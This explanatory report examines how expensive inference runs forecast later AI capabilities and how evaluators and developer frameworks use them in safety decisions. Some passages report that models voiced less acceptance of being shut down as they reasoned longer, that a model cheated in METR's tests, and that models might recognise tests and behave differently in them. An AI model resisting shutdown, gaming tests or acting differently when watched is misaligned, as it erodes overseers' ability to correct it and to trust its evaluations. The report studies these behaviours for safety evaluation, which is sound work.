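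The expensive results are informative because they predicted which individual tasks cheaper models would later solve. General progress alone can raise the average score, but it doesn't explain why the amplified model solved those particular tasks first.

Suppose the present model fails at 100 tasks at ordinary cost. With expensive inference it solves 40 of them, and a later model solves 60 of the 100 at ordinary cost. If success in the expensive run were unrelated to later success, the later model should solve about 60% of those 40 tasks, or 24. If it solves 36, the tasks solved in the expensive run were unusually likely to become cheap to solve.

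The evaluators can score the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a solved task as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose the later model solves 36 of the 40 tasks that the amplified model solved and 24 of the other 60. A trend forecaster who correctly expects 60% overall, and so gives every task a 60% chance, scores 0.24. A forecaster who gives 90% to each task in the first group and 40% to each in the second scores 0.18, so the expensive run has added information that the trend didn't contain.

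One such test wouldn't be enough, because all the tasks would use the same present model and mostly the same later ones. The evaluators would have to repeat it over several generations of models, using new tasks each time, since testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer.

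## On which tasks does extra inference reveal later capability, and where does it fail?

McFadyen and colleagues collected the closest existing data to such a test. They ran several generations of models on the same tasks with the same scaffold and budgets to measure how scores depend on inference compute, not to test forecasts. Their results still show which tasks benefit from extra inference and how newer models differ from the older ones that an evaluator might have amplified.

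The main experiment covered Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks came from five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software problems
- FrontierMath: 12 of the public problems
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions
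- HealthBench: 100 of the harder medical conversations, which a judge model marks against doctors' checklists

Each model did ten runs of every task, five with oracle feedback and five without. The models could run code on the first three benchmarks but had no tools on the other two. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data from ten models on 71 hacking exercises and from five models on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Those models did five runs of each task, all with oracle feedback.

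### Gains beyond the usual budget

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose between the largest budget that other evaluators normally use and their own, higher limit. The figure after ± in the table is the spread across models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
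|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems flat in the fourth column only because its budget rose by just 37%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget may be almost as large as FrontierMath's, though it could be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. HealthBench is flat on both measures, since 625 times the usual budget added almost nothing to its score.

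The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam don't predict any one model's gain well, because the spread across models is nearly as large as the average. A gain of 11.7 points on 12 problems is also less than one and a half extra problems per model. Oracle feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without.

AISI's later summary of this research reports larger gains on software tasks than the table does, mainly because it starts from a smaller budget. In the summary, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The table shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, but it starts at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement has already happened.

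The 25% is also probably a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. AISI gives a similar figure of 22% for part of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam, which can't be in points because the whole rise from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points. On TerminalBench, the average score at 10 million tokens was 65.7%. A relative gain of 25% would mean a score of about 53% at 1 million tokens and a rise of 13 points, of which only 1.3 came after 7.3 million. Both accounts can therefore be right, since an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would miss a lot on TerminalBench but would miss little by stopping at 7.3 million.

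### What a flat curve means

McFadyen and colleagues count a model's score as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this measure, every model was still improving at the budget limit on TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, while every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens on HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between the usual budget and the limit. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

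FrontierMath is the most informative benchmark for forecasting. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as inference increased, while later ones mostly kept improving. An evaluator who gave GPT-5 extra inference in August 2025 would have seen its scores level off and might have mistaken GPT-5's limit for a limit on later models.

A model can also stop improving with extra inference either because it has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps.

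On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 92–100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A bigger token budget would not have helped those runs much, though a different prompt, new tools or a fresh start might have. But on TerminalBench, more than a third of unsuccessful runs used up their tokens, so its scores are more clearly a lower bound.

### New tasks, steadier success and fewer tokens

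A newer model can score higher than an older one because it solves tasks the older one couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- **Reliability** is how often a model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
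- **Efficiency** is how many output tokens it uses when it succeeds.

They fitted a line to each quantity to estimate how it changes with a model's release date. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models for a task of average difficulty, with reach and reliability in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
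| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, the gains in reach were largest on the harder tasks. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain, because they come from 12 public problems that newer models may have seen in training.

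The token savings are too small to make a very expensive run cheap in a year. On the 27 hacking exercises that all ten models could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. At that rate, a run that takes 100 times the ordinary number of tokens would still take about 40 times the ordinary number a year later. Most of the fall in cost would have to come from cheaper tokens, or from a model that no longer needs repeated attempts.

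### How much notice did the older models give?

Repeated attempts with an older model can reveal reliability gains in advance. If the older model solves a task in one run out of five, ten runs give it an 89% chance of at least one success. A newer model that solves the task nearly every time is more reliable at something the older model could already do.

Gains in reach come from tasks that the older models did not solve reliably, even with millions of tokens, oracle feedback and permission to submit hundreds of answers. Expensive runs of the older models were little help in predicting these gains, which made up much of the progress on the hacking exercises between April 2025 and April 2026.

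"Out of reach" here includes tasks that a model solved once, so the older models' results may still have contained early signs of later capability. A single success may be the evidence a forecaster needs, if a good checker has confirmed it, but requiring two successes tends to miss abilities that show up rarely. A model that solves a task in 10% of runs has a 92% chance of getting fewer than two successes in five runs, and a 74% chance in ten. A hundred runs would almost certainly produce at least one success. Some of the measured gain in reach may therefore be a gain in reliability, from a level too low to show up consistently in five or ten runs.

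McFadyen and colleagues found large gains in reach, but *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that reinforcement learning added almost nothing to reach. That study compared each trained model with the model it started from, whereas McFadyen and colleagues compared successive commercial releases, which may also differ in their data and initial training. If both results hold, new abilities come mostly from changes in data and initial training, and an evaluator can't reproduce those abilities by running the current model for longer.

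Success in an expensive run doesn't guarantee later success either. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Chance could explain some of this. If two models each solve a task half the time and each gets five runs, the newer one will record fewer successes about 38% of the time.

An analyst could run a better test on the study's data by listing, for each older model, the tasks it solved only at a large budget and the tasks it never solved, then checking which of them the next models solved at a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues did not report that comparison, but they do report that newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets on all six benchmarks. This fits the idea that results that first need a large budget later need only a small one, but the correlations are modest, and five of the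 six come from only six models.

### Work that a model can check

Extra inference helps most when a model can detect and fix its mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, the error message gives the model new information that it can use in its next attempt. A model that only thinks for longer has to find its mistakes using the same knowledge that led to them.

A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) separates these effects. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks in four ways, with the same total budget for each.

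| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length, one answer | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Several answers, keep the best | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| One agent that revises its code after feedback | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| One agent that writes and another that reviews | 62.2% | 91.1% |

At 1,000 tokens, feedback did not help because the model had no budget left to act on it. At 20,000 tokens, every method that used feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks, while the two methods without it levelled off well below 100%. With 15 tasks, each task accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between using feedback and not using it is large.

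McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on TerminalBench, where models that could submit repeatedly got most of the benefit within 5 submissions with oracle feedback, but needed up to 14 without it. On FrontierMath, 3 submissions were enough in either case, perhaps because models there can test their ideas by running code before they submit.

These are therefore the tasks where an amplified model's successes are most informative about later models. They are also the tasks where developers can most easily train a model on its own successes, again because successful attempts can be identified without relying on the model.

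### Information the model doesn't have

More inference can't supply a fact that isn't in the model, the prompt or the tools. A later model that learns the fact in training may succeed on its first try at a task the earlier model would have failed however many tries it had.

Extra inference can help little on image tasks, because a model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong starting point. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 questions about images, including tasks that involve counting objects or tracing paths. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting multiplied the cost per question by nearly 100 and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two questions to nine. Spending 31 times as much on Anthropic's Fable 5 didn't raise its accuracy at all. People did far better than any of the models. A later model with better vision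 could score much higher on this test, and even the hundredfold increase in spending would have given evaluators almost no warning.

Missing medical knowledge may explain the flat curve on HealthBench too, but McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the judge model or the scaffold could be responsible. The models had no way to look anything up. To test whether knowledge is the obstacle, an evaluator can give the current model a search tool or the relevant documents. If its score then rises, a later model that has learned the material might do as well without them.

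### Judgment without feedback

A model giving medical advice also gets no immediate feedback on whether its answer was good. Yet HealthBench, which tests medical advice, showed the largest gain from splitting one long run into ten shorter ones. The share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%.

Part of that rise is probably noise in the marking. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models mark a sample of the answers again. The original judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differed from theirs by about 0.24, and were too high about as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They do in an average score, but not when one good mark in ten attempts is enough, because a single mark that is too high can then turn a failure into a success, whatever the other nine marks are.

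The effect can be large. An answer counted as good if it scored at least 0.38. If every answer to a question deserved 0.25, errors of that size would give each one an almost 30% chance of passing. Ten answers would then have a 97% chance of producing at least one pass if the errors were independent. The actual errors tended to fall on the same questions, which weakens the effect, but the 28-point gain still overstates how often the models gave good advice. Marking was much more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, where the original judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the 19-point gain there is sound.

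A curve can also be flat because of the model rather than the kind of task. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgment of agents that run their own experiments. Following a plan published beforehand, it varied how much the models reasoned on 66 tasks. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low. An evaluator who had given extra reasoning only to Sonnet 4.5 might have concluded that reasoning doesn't help with scientific judgment, when in fact Sonnet 4.5 couldn't make use of it. MIRI separately compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and also found that the benefit of longer reasoning depended on both the model and the task.

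### Long work that can't be split

On some tasks, ten short attempts do worse than one long attempt unless the total token budget is large. Splitting the same budget over ten runs began to score higher than one long run at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. The threshold was between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, at least 9 million on FrontierMath, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. At the full budget, splitting raised the average score by only 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

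The Last Ones is an extreme case. Each step depends on the one before, and completing the task takes at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator with 100 million tokens could use them all on one run that might succeed, or on ten parallel runs of 10 million tokens that would all be expected to fail. Choosing the parallel runs would make the task seem impossible.

On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the inference budget across several short runs. On both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Evaluators who rely on many short attempts, as most older pass@k research did, may therefore miss more of what each new generation of models can do.

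Long runs also have limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares solutions that the same agent produces with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and expresses the improvement in Elo points. A natural baseline is to spend the extra tokens on independent attempts and keep the best one. If ten attempts are compared with one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the best is among the ten. Those odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so ten times the tokens are worth 400 points with a perfect way to pick the best attempt.

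At first, the agents in the study gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, so continuing a run was better than starting again. Their gains later slowed to that rate or below. After that point, it is better to use further tokens on a new attempt, provided the task allows one and someone can tell which attempt is best. An evaluator can look for this point on a few tasks and use it to decide how long to make each run.

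### Tokens and human time

Some tasks need many tokens simply because they are long. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. This number grows with the time a skilled person needs, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which implies that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

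AISI's examples imply a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so an exponent of 1.0 would multiply the tokens by 2,400. Going from thousands to billions multiplies them by at least 100,000, which takes an exponent of about 1.5. The examples may describe typical runs instead of the cheapest ones. AISI also doesn't specify which quantity it raised to the power. If human time rises as tokens to the power 0.7, then tokens rise as human time to the power 1.4, and the figures nearly agree.

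Other estimates fall on both sides of 1:

- *Think Fast* (2026) measures the difficulty of questions by how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needs. Ten times the human time corresponds to about 15 times the tokens.
- Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 mathematics problems that people solve with the help of programming. For the four strongest base models with good data, exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.81, so ten times the human time took roughly 3 to 6.5 times the tokens.

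Holmes and Schmitt tested the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that machines lose ground to people as problems get harder, which would make the exponent greater than 1. They counted tokens from both failed and successful attempts, but left out problems that a model solved less than half the time. When they lowered that threshold to a quarter, GPT-5.4's exponent rose from 0.64 to 0.75. It would probably rise further if they could include the hardest problems, on which a model may spend any number of tokens without succeeding. The result is good evidence about problems a model can already solve, but weak evidence about the harder ones that interest forecasters.

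Evaluators can use the relation between task length and tokens to avoid mistaking too small a budget for a lack of ability. If an hour-long task takes a million tokens, a 20-hour task should take about 8 million at an exponent of 0.7 and 20 million at 1.0, so a failure with 5 million tokens wouldn't show whether the model could do the task. The estimate needs a generous margin, since The Last Ones is about a 20-hour task and needed more tokens than this. Redwood Research distinguishes using more inference because a task is larger from using extra inference on the same task. Only the second is amplification in the sense that matters for forecasting, so a budget that grows only with task length doesn't count.

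### When more reasoning gives worse answers

The curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study can't go down, because a run counts as a success once any of its submissions is correct. This scoring is reasonable when a checker stops the run, but it hides cases where longer reasoning makes the final answer worse.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one experiment, they asked the models to use different amounts of reasoning. In another, they had each model answer each question five times and compared its shorter responses with its longer ones.

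The simplest task was counting. The prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics or code, and asked how many objects there were. The answer was always two. Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with more reasoning, and to about 80% when the irrelevant material was code. With five irrelevant statements, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest responses and 30% for its longest. The models' reasoning often mentioned the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material.

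Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. The best predictor was study hours. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, the longest responses contained a lot of second-guessing and were less accurate than the shortest.

The comparison between short and long responses does not establish that length causes errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused. The experiment with requested budgets avoids this problem, and its effects were smaller and less consistent. For instance, R1's large drop on the counting task appeared only when it chose its own length. All nine models also did well on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks at every length, and Gema and colleagues had to build special tasks to find most of the failures.

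No one seems to have repeated these tests on current models, but newer studies have found similar effects on other tasks. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to draw conclusions from images of physical apparatus. Increasing the reasoning effort from low to high raised the score of OpenAI's Sol model from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions, but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol also did worse on some kinds of apparatus, though that could be luck, since there were ten questions of each kind. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra reasoning starts to hurt performance at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

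*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also reports that agents fail at high effort on some tasks they solved at low effort, even when the total score goes up. Random variation alone could produce this, since a model that solves a task half the time at either setting will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort in a quarter of comparisons.

On other tasks, more reasoning works. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements about which things are in front of or behind others. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 statements. At high effort, it still got 94% right on chains of 2,048, but only 65% when the same problems were reworded without changing their meaning, even though it had not run out of tokens.

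Longer reasoning can still hurt current models, though how often depends on the model and the task. An evaluator who tests a model only at its highest reasoning setting may see it fail and wrongly predict that later models will fail too. Testing at several settings avoids this mistake, because success at any setting is a better guide to what a later model could do than failure at the highest one.

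### Capability and disposition

Expensive runs on today's models are a much weaker guide to how later models will tend to behave than to what they will be able to do. Safety researchers also want to predict behavior, for example whether later models will be honest and whether they will act differently when they notice that someone is testing them.

Developers train models to succeed at tasks, so a later model will probably do easily what a current model does with difficulty. There is no similar reason to expect a later model to have the dispositions, such as honesty, that a current model shows after long reasoning. A developer can make a model more or less honest by changing the training data or rewards, without changing the amount of compute.

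Results from Gema and colleagues support this caution. They gave models multiple-choice questions from an older set of safety tests, including how the model would feel if its developer unplugged it to make way for a better one. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at 71% to 72%. This was the only safety test with a clear and steady decline in Sonnet 4, and most results for the other models were flat or noisy.

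The three models did not all move in the same direction, as they should have if extra inference revealed a disposition that all later models would share. The change therefore seems to depend on how each developer trained its model. The questions also measure only how a model describes itself, and Sonnet 4 often wrote that it was unsure whether its stated wish to continue was real. None of this directly tests honesty or awareness of being tested, and a model that recognized the questions as a safety test might have changed its answers as a result.

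Some dispositions require an ability, which extra inference might reveal. For example, a model has to recognize a test to behave differently in it. If a present model can work out from small inconsistencies that a scenario is artificial, but only after very long reasoning, a later one may notice at once. An evaluator could measure this with ordinary capability methods, by mixing real and artificial scenarios and asking the model which are which at several inference budgets. Success only at high budgets would suggest that later models may see through tests more easily, but it would not show whether they would use that knowledge to hide anything.

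Long runs are still a good way to study how an evaluator's current model behaves, since they give it more chances to misbehave. Such runs revealed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, which shows that behavior doesn't necessarily improve as models become more capable. Evaluators have to test each new model's dispositions directly, and at more than one reasoning length, since Sonnet 4's answers changed when only the length did.

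## How do evaluators use high-budget runs in safety decisions?

Evaluators have used high-budget runs most extensively in cybersecurity, where software can confirm each success in a hacking exercise and a determined attacker may be willing to spend far more than an ordinary user.

### What larger budgets revealed in cybersecurity

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that the usual budgets for hacking tests had become too small. Until late 2025, larger budgets mostly raised the cost of testing without improving results, because models lost track of long tasks and couldn't recover from their mistakes. Since November 2025, the newest models have made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

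Each team ran models from before and during that month on some of its private exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The figure of about 8% of tasks that models solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens comes from this study. That is about six exercises if AISI's suite had 71, as in the data McFadyen and colleagues used. Tests that stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed these successes, which many users could already have afforded at an average of $10 a run.

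AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2 to 4 million tokens helps as much as going from 32 to 64 million. Evaluators can expect further gains from larger budgets, but each gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which starts to rise again at large budgets. Calculating it only at the largest budget can therefore make a capability look more expensive than it is. In a safety decision, that error would make the capability seem out of reach for people who could afford it, so AISI recommends calculating cost per success at several budgets.

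The two teams tested only hacking, and they couldn't separate the models' contribution to the gain from the scaffold's. Their samples were large enough to show that scores rise with the budget, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI adds that METR's results suggest the same gains may not appear on all software engineering tasks.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

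AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon. It used a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%, and its method accounted for runs that the budget had cut short. The figures in the table are approximate and cover only narrow hacking exercises.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6× |
| The frontier at the time of the study | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7× |

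Using 20 times as many tokens lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have thought that the best models were far from able to do tasks that take an expert a full day.

The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier estimated, from runs with 2.5 million tokens per task, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra compute. A trend 60% steeper than the earlier estimate would double horizons about every 2.9 months, multiplying them by about 17 in a year instead of 6. A government that planned around the slower trend could therefore act much too late, though the comparison is rough because the 4.7-month and 60% figures cover different periods.

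The same numbers can be used to estimate when cheaper runs will catch up. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at the low-budget rate. If that rate continues, a model will do with 2.5 million tokens in 13 months what frontier models did with 50 million. Under the general price trend, in which the cost of a fixed result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a 20-fold drop in cost would take 16 to 22 months. The 13-month estimate deserves more weight here because it comes from hacking tasks.

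Because of these results, AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports reach and reliability at each budget. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget increases.

### Brown's proposal

Noam Brown thinks evaluators should routinely project how their results would change with more compute. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, he calls current safety evaluations broken because they typically use less than $100 of inference, while a state could easily spend $10 million. In his ICML talk, he also proposes that developers update their preparedness frameworks, the documents that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

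Publishing curves is the easiest part of this to defend, since it adds little work once the runs exist. Projecting them to much higher budgets is harder to defend. Going from $100 to $10 million multiplies the budget by 100,000, which is almost 17 doublings. A curve that gained 5 points per doubling would gain 83 points over that range, so a straight line would predict near-perfect scores on almost any test. The real curve would probably level off, and cheap runs can't show where. The statistical forecasts described earlier had problems over much shorter ranges, so any projection needs wide error bars. An evaluator can narrow them by running a few tasks at $1,000 or $10,000.

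Brown calls test-time compute "a window into the future" and suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the usual rates, that 10,000-fold drop would take four to six years. By the most favorable comparison, the cost of the o3-preview result on ARC-AGI-1 did fall almost as fast as in Brown's example, so the example is conceivable, but it would be a poor default for planning.

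If a capability takes a great deal of inference, someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also needs enough chips to run it at that scale. Brown therefore thinks weights become relatively less important as inference matters more, although protecting them still matters enormously. The need for chips becomes a weaker barrier to thieves as inference costs fall, and a high-budget study can help estimate how long that barrier will last.

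In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, a May 2026 post on Hugging Face, Cerruti proposes that evaluators include the adversary's budget in the threat model, their account of who might cause harm and how. Developers would then state the test conditions with every safety claim. Instead of "the model can't do this", a developer might write "the model failed in 20 runs per task, at up to $500 a run, with these tools". Adversaries can also spend compute on getting past a model's refusals, so claims about safeguards should include the same conditions.

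Critics objected that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model reasons for longer, had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Whether it needs a separate card depends on how Google tested the underlying model. If the tests already used as much inference as Deep Think does, the existing card could cover both. If they used much less, the card is incomplete even for the ordinary model, because customers can run that model many times to build a mode that uses more inference. Requiring a card for each product would not fix this gap in the ordinary model's card. A rule that made developers state the range of inference budgets a safety claim covers would address both the gap and the critics' objection.

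### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets no minimum inference budget for tests. However, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns well-resourced teams, such as a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs. A $100 test can't show what such a team could get from a model.

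Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on cost. The company would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause.

A model that could do the researchers' work at 50 times their cost would not meet the first condition. Its cost would have to fall tenfold, which takes 1 to 1.4 years at the usual rates. Anthropic could therefore learn from a very expensive run that the threshold was about a year away, although the policy doesn't require such a run.

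Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had more specific rules. Its changelog mentions using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic also had to repeat its full tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so tripling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods raises it ninefold.

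In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold steps but dropped the 1% and the buffer, explaining that the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It promised instead to match the effort it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the current text has neither the fourfold steps nor the buffer.

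Anthropic also fell short of the early rules in its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best one. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk from both problems to be low.

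High-budget runs could have helped measure that buffer. At exchange rates between 1.16 and 2, matching a model with six times the training compute takes roughly 8 to 36 times the inference. If a model stayed below a threshold with 36 times its usual inference, Anthropic would have had some direct evidence of a sixfold margin. The test would overstate the margin on tasks where extra inference doesn't help.

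OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI plans frequent, cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and occasional, more rigorous "Deep Dives", which would be the natural place for high-budget runs. But the same post notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests, so readers can't tell how far the true capability might lie above the lower bound.

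That may change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Legal rules are mostly based on training compute rather than high-budget runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Act's Code of Practice and a California law. This framework depends on legal compute thresholds of this kind, unlike OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework.

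At an exchange rate of 1.16 to 1.4, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's compute threshold could match one trained at the threshold by using 14 to 25 times as much inference. But MIRI concludes that inference scaling doesn't completely break such thresholds, because the gains level off and models with more training score higher at any inference budget. Evaluators can still use the thresholds to pick out the models that most need testing, but not to decide how much inference the tests should use.

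### A preview study, step by step

None of these texts tells an evaluator how to turn a high-budget run into a decision. The following procedure combines AISI's methods with the forecasting methods from earlier sections:

1. **Fix the tasks, the verifier and the decision.** The evaluators write down what score would change the decision before they run anything. They tell the model whether its answers are right only if a real user could find out too, for example by running the code.
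2. **Choose a range of budgets.** The range starts at ordinary use and ends at what a plausible adversary could pay. The high end shows what well-funded groups could do, and the low end shows what nearly anyone could do.
3. **Run every task several times at the largest budget.** If the software records when each run first succeeds, the evaluators can calculate the score at every smaller budget from the same runs.
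4. **Separate reach from reliability.** The results for individual tasks show whether the model solves a few tasks nearly always or many tasks occasionally.
5. **Convert the cost premium into a range of dates.** The evaluators use more than one rate of decline, since the rates disagree.
6. **Register the forecast, and score it later.** They publish the probabilities before the later models exist, and test those models with the same tasks and verifier.

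McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves in the way that the third step describes. The score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (runs that first succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

This saves a lot of money because evaluators don't need separate runs at each budget. But the calculated score at a low budget, such as 2 million tokens, may be too low, because a model that has 50 million tokens to use may work less hastily than one that has 2 million.

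### A worked example

In an AISI example with invented numbers, a model succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If evaluators required stronger safeguards once the success rate reached 25%, the result at 50 million tokens would trigger that requirement, but the result at 2 million would not.

The two averages don't show how the model's successes are spread across tasks. At the extremes, a 5% score at 2 million tokens could mean that the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, or that it solves every task 5% of the time. Instead of one run at 50 million tokens, a user could make 25 separate runs at 2 million. The share of tasks solved at least once would stay at 5% in the first case but rise to 72% in the second, if the runs are independent. Evaluators need the results for each task, because in the second case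 the model crosses the 25% line without any long runs.

Evaluators also need to know how precise the 30% estimate is. With 71 tasks, if the model either always or never solves each task, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%. Running the same tasks again wouldn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Since the interval includes the 25% line, a cautious evaluator would treat the line as crossed.

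From 2 to 50 million tokens, the score rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve flat at 1 point per tenfold increase, so the 30% score is a lower bound unless the rise has slowed sharply near the end. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens, or roughly $130 a run at AISI's prices.

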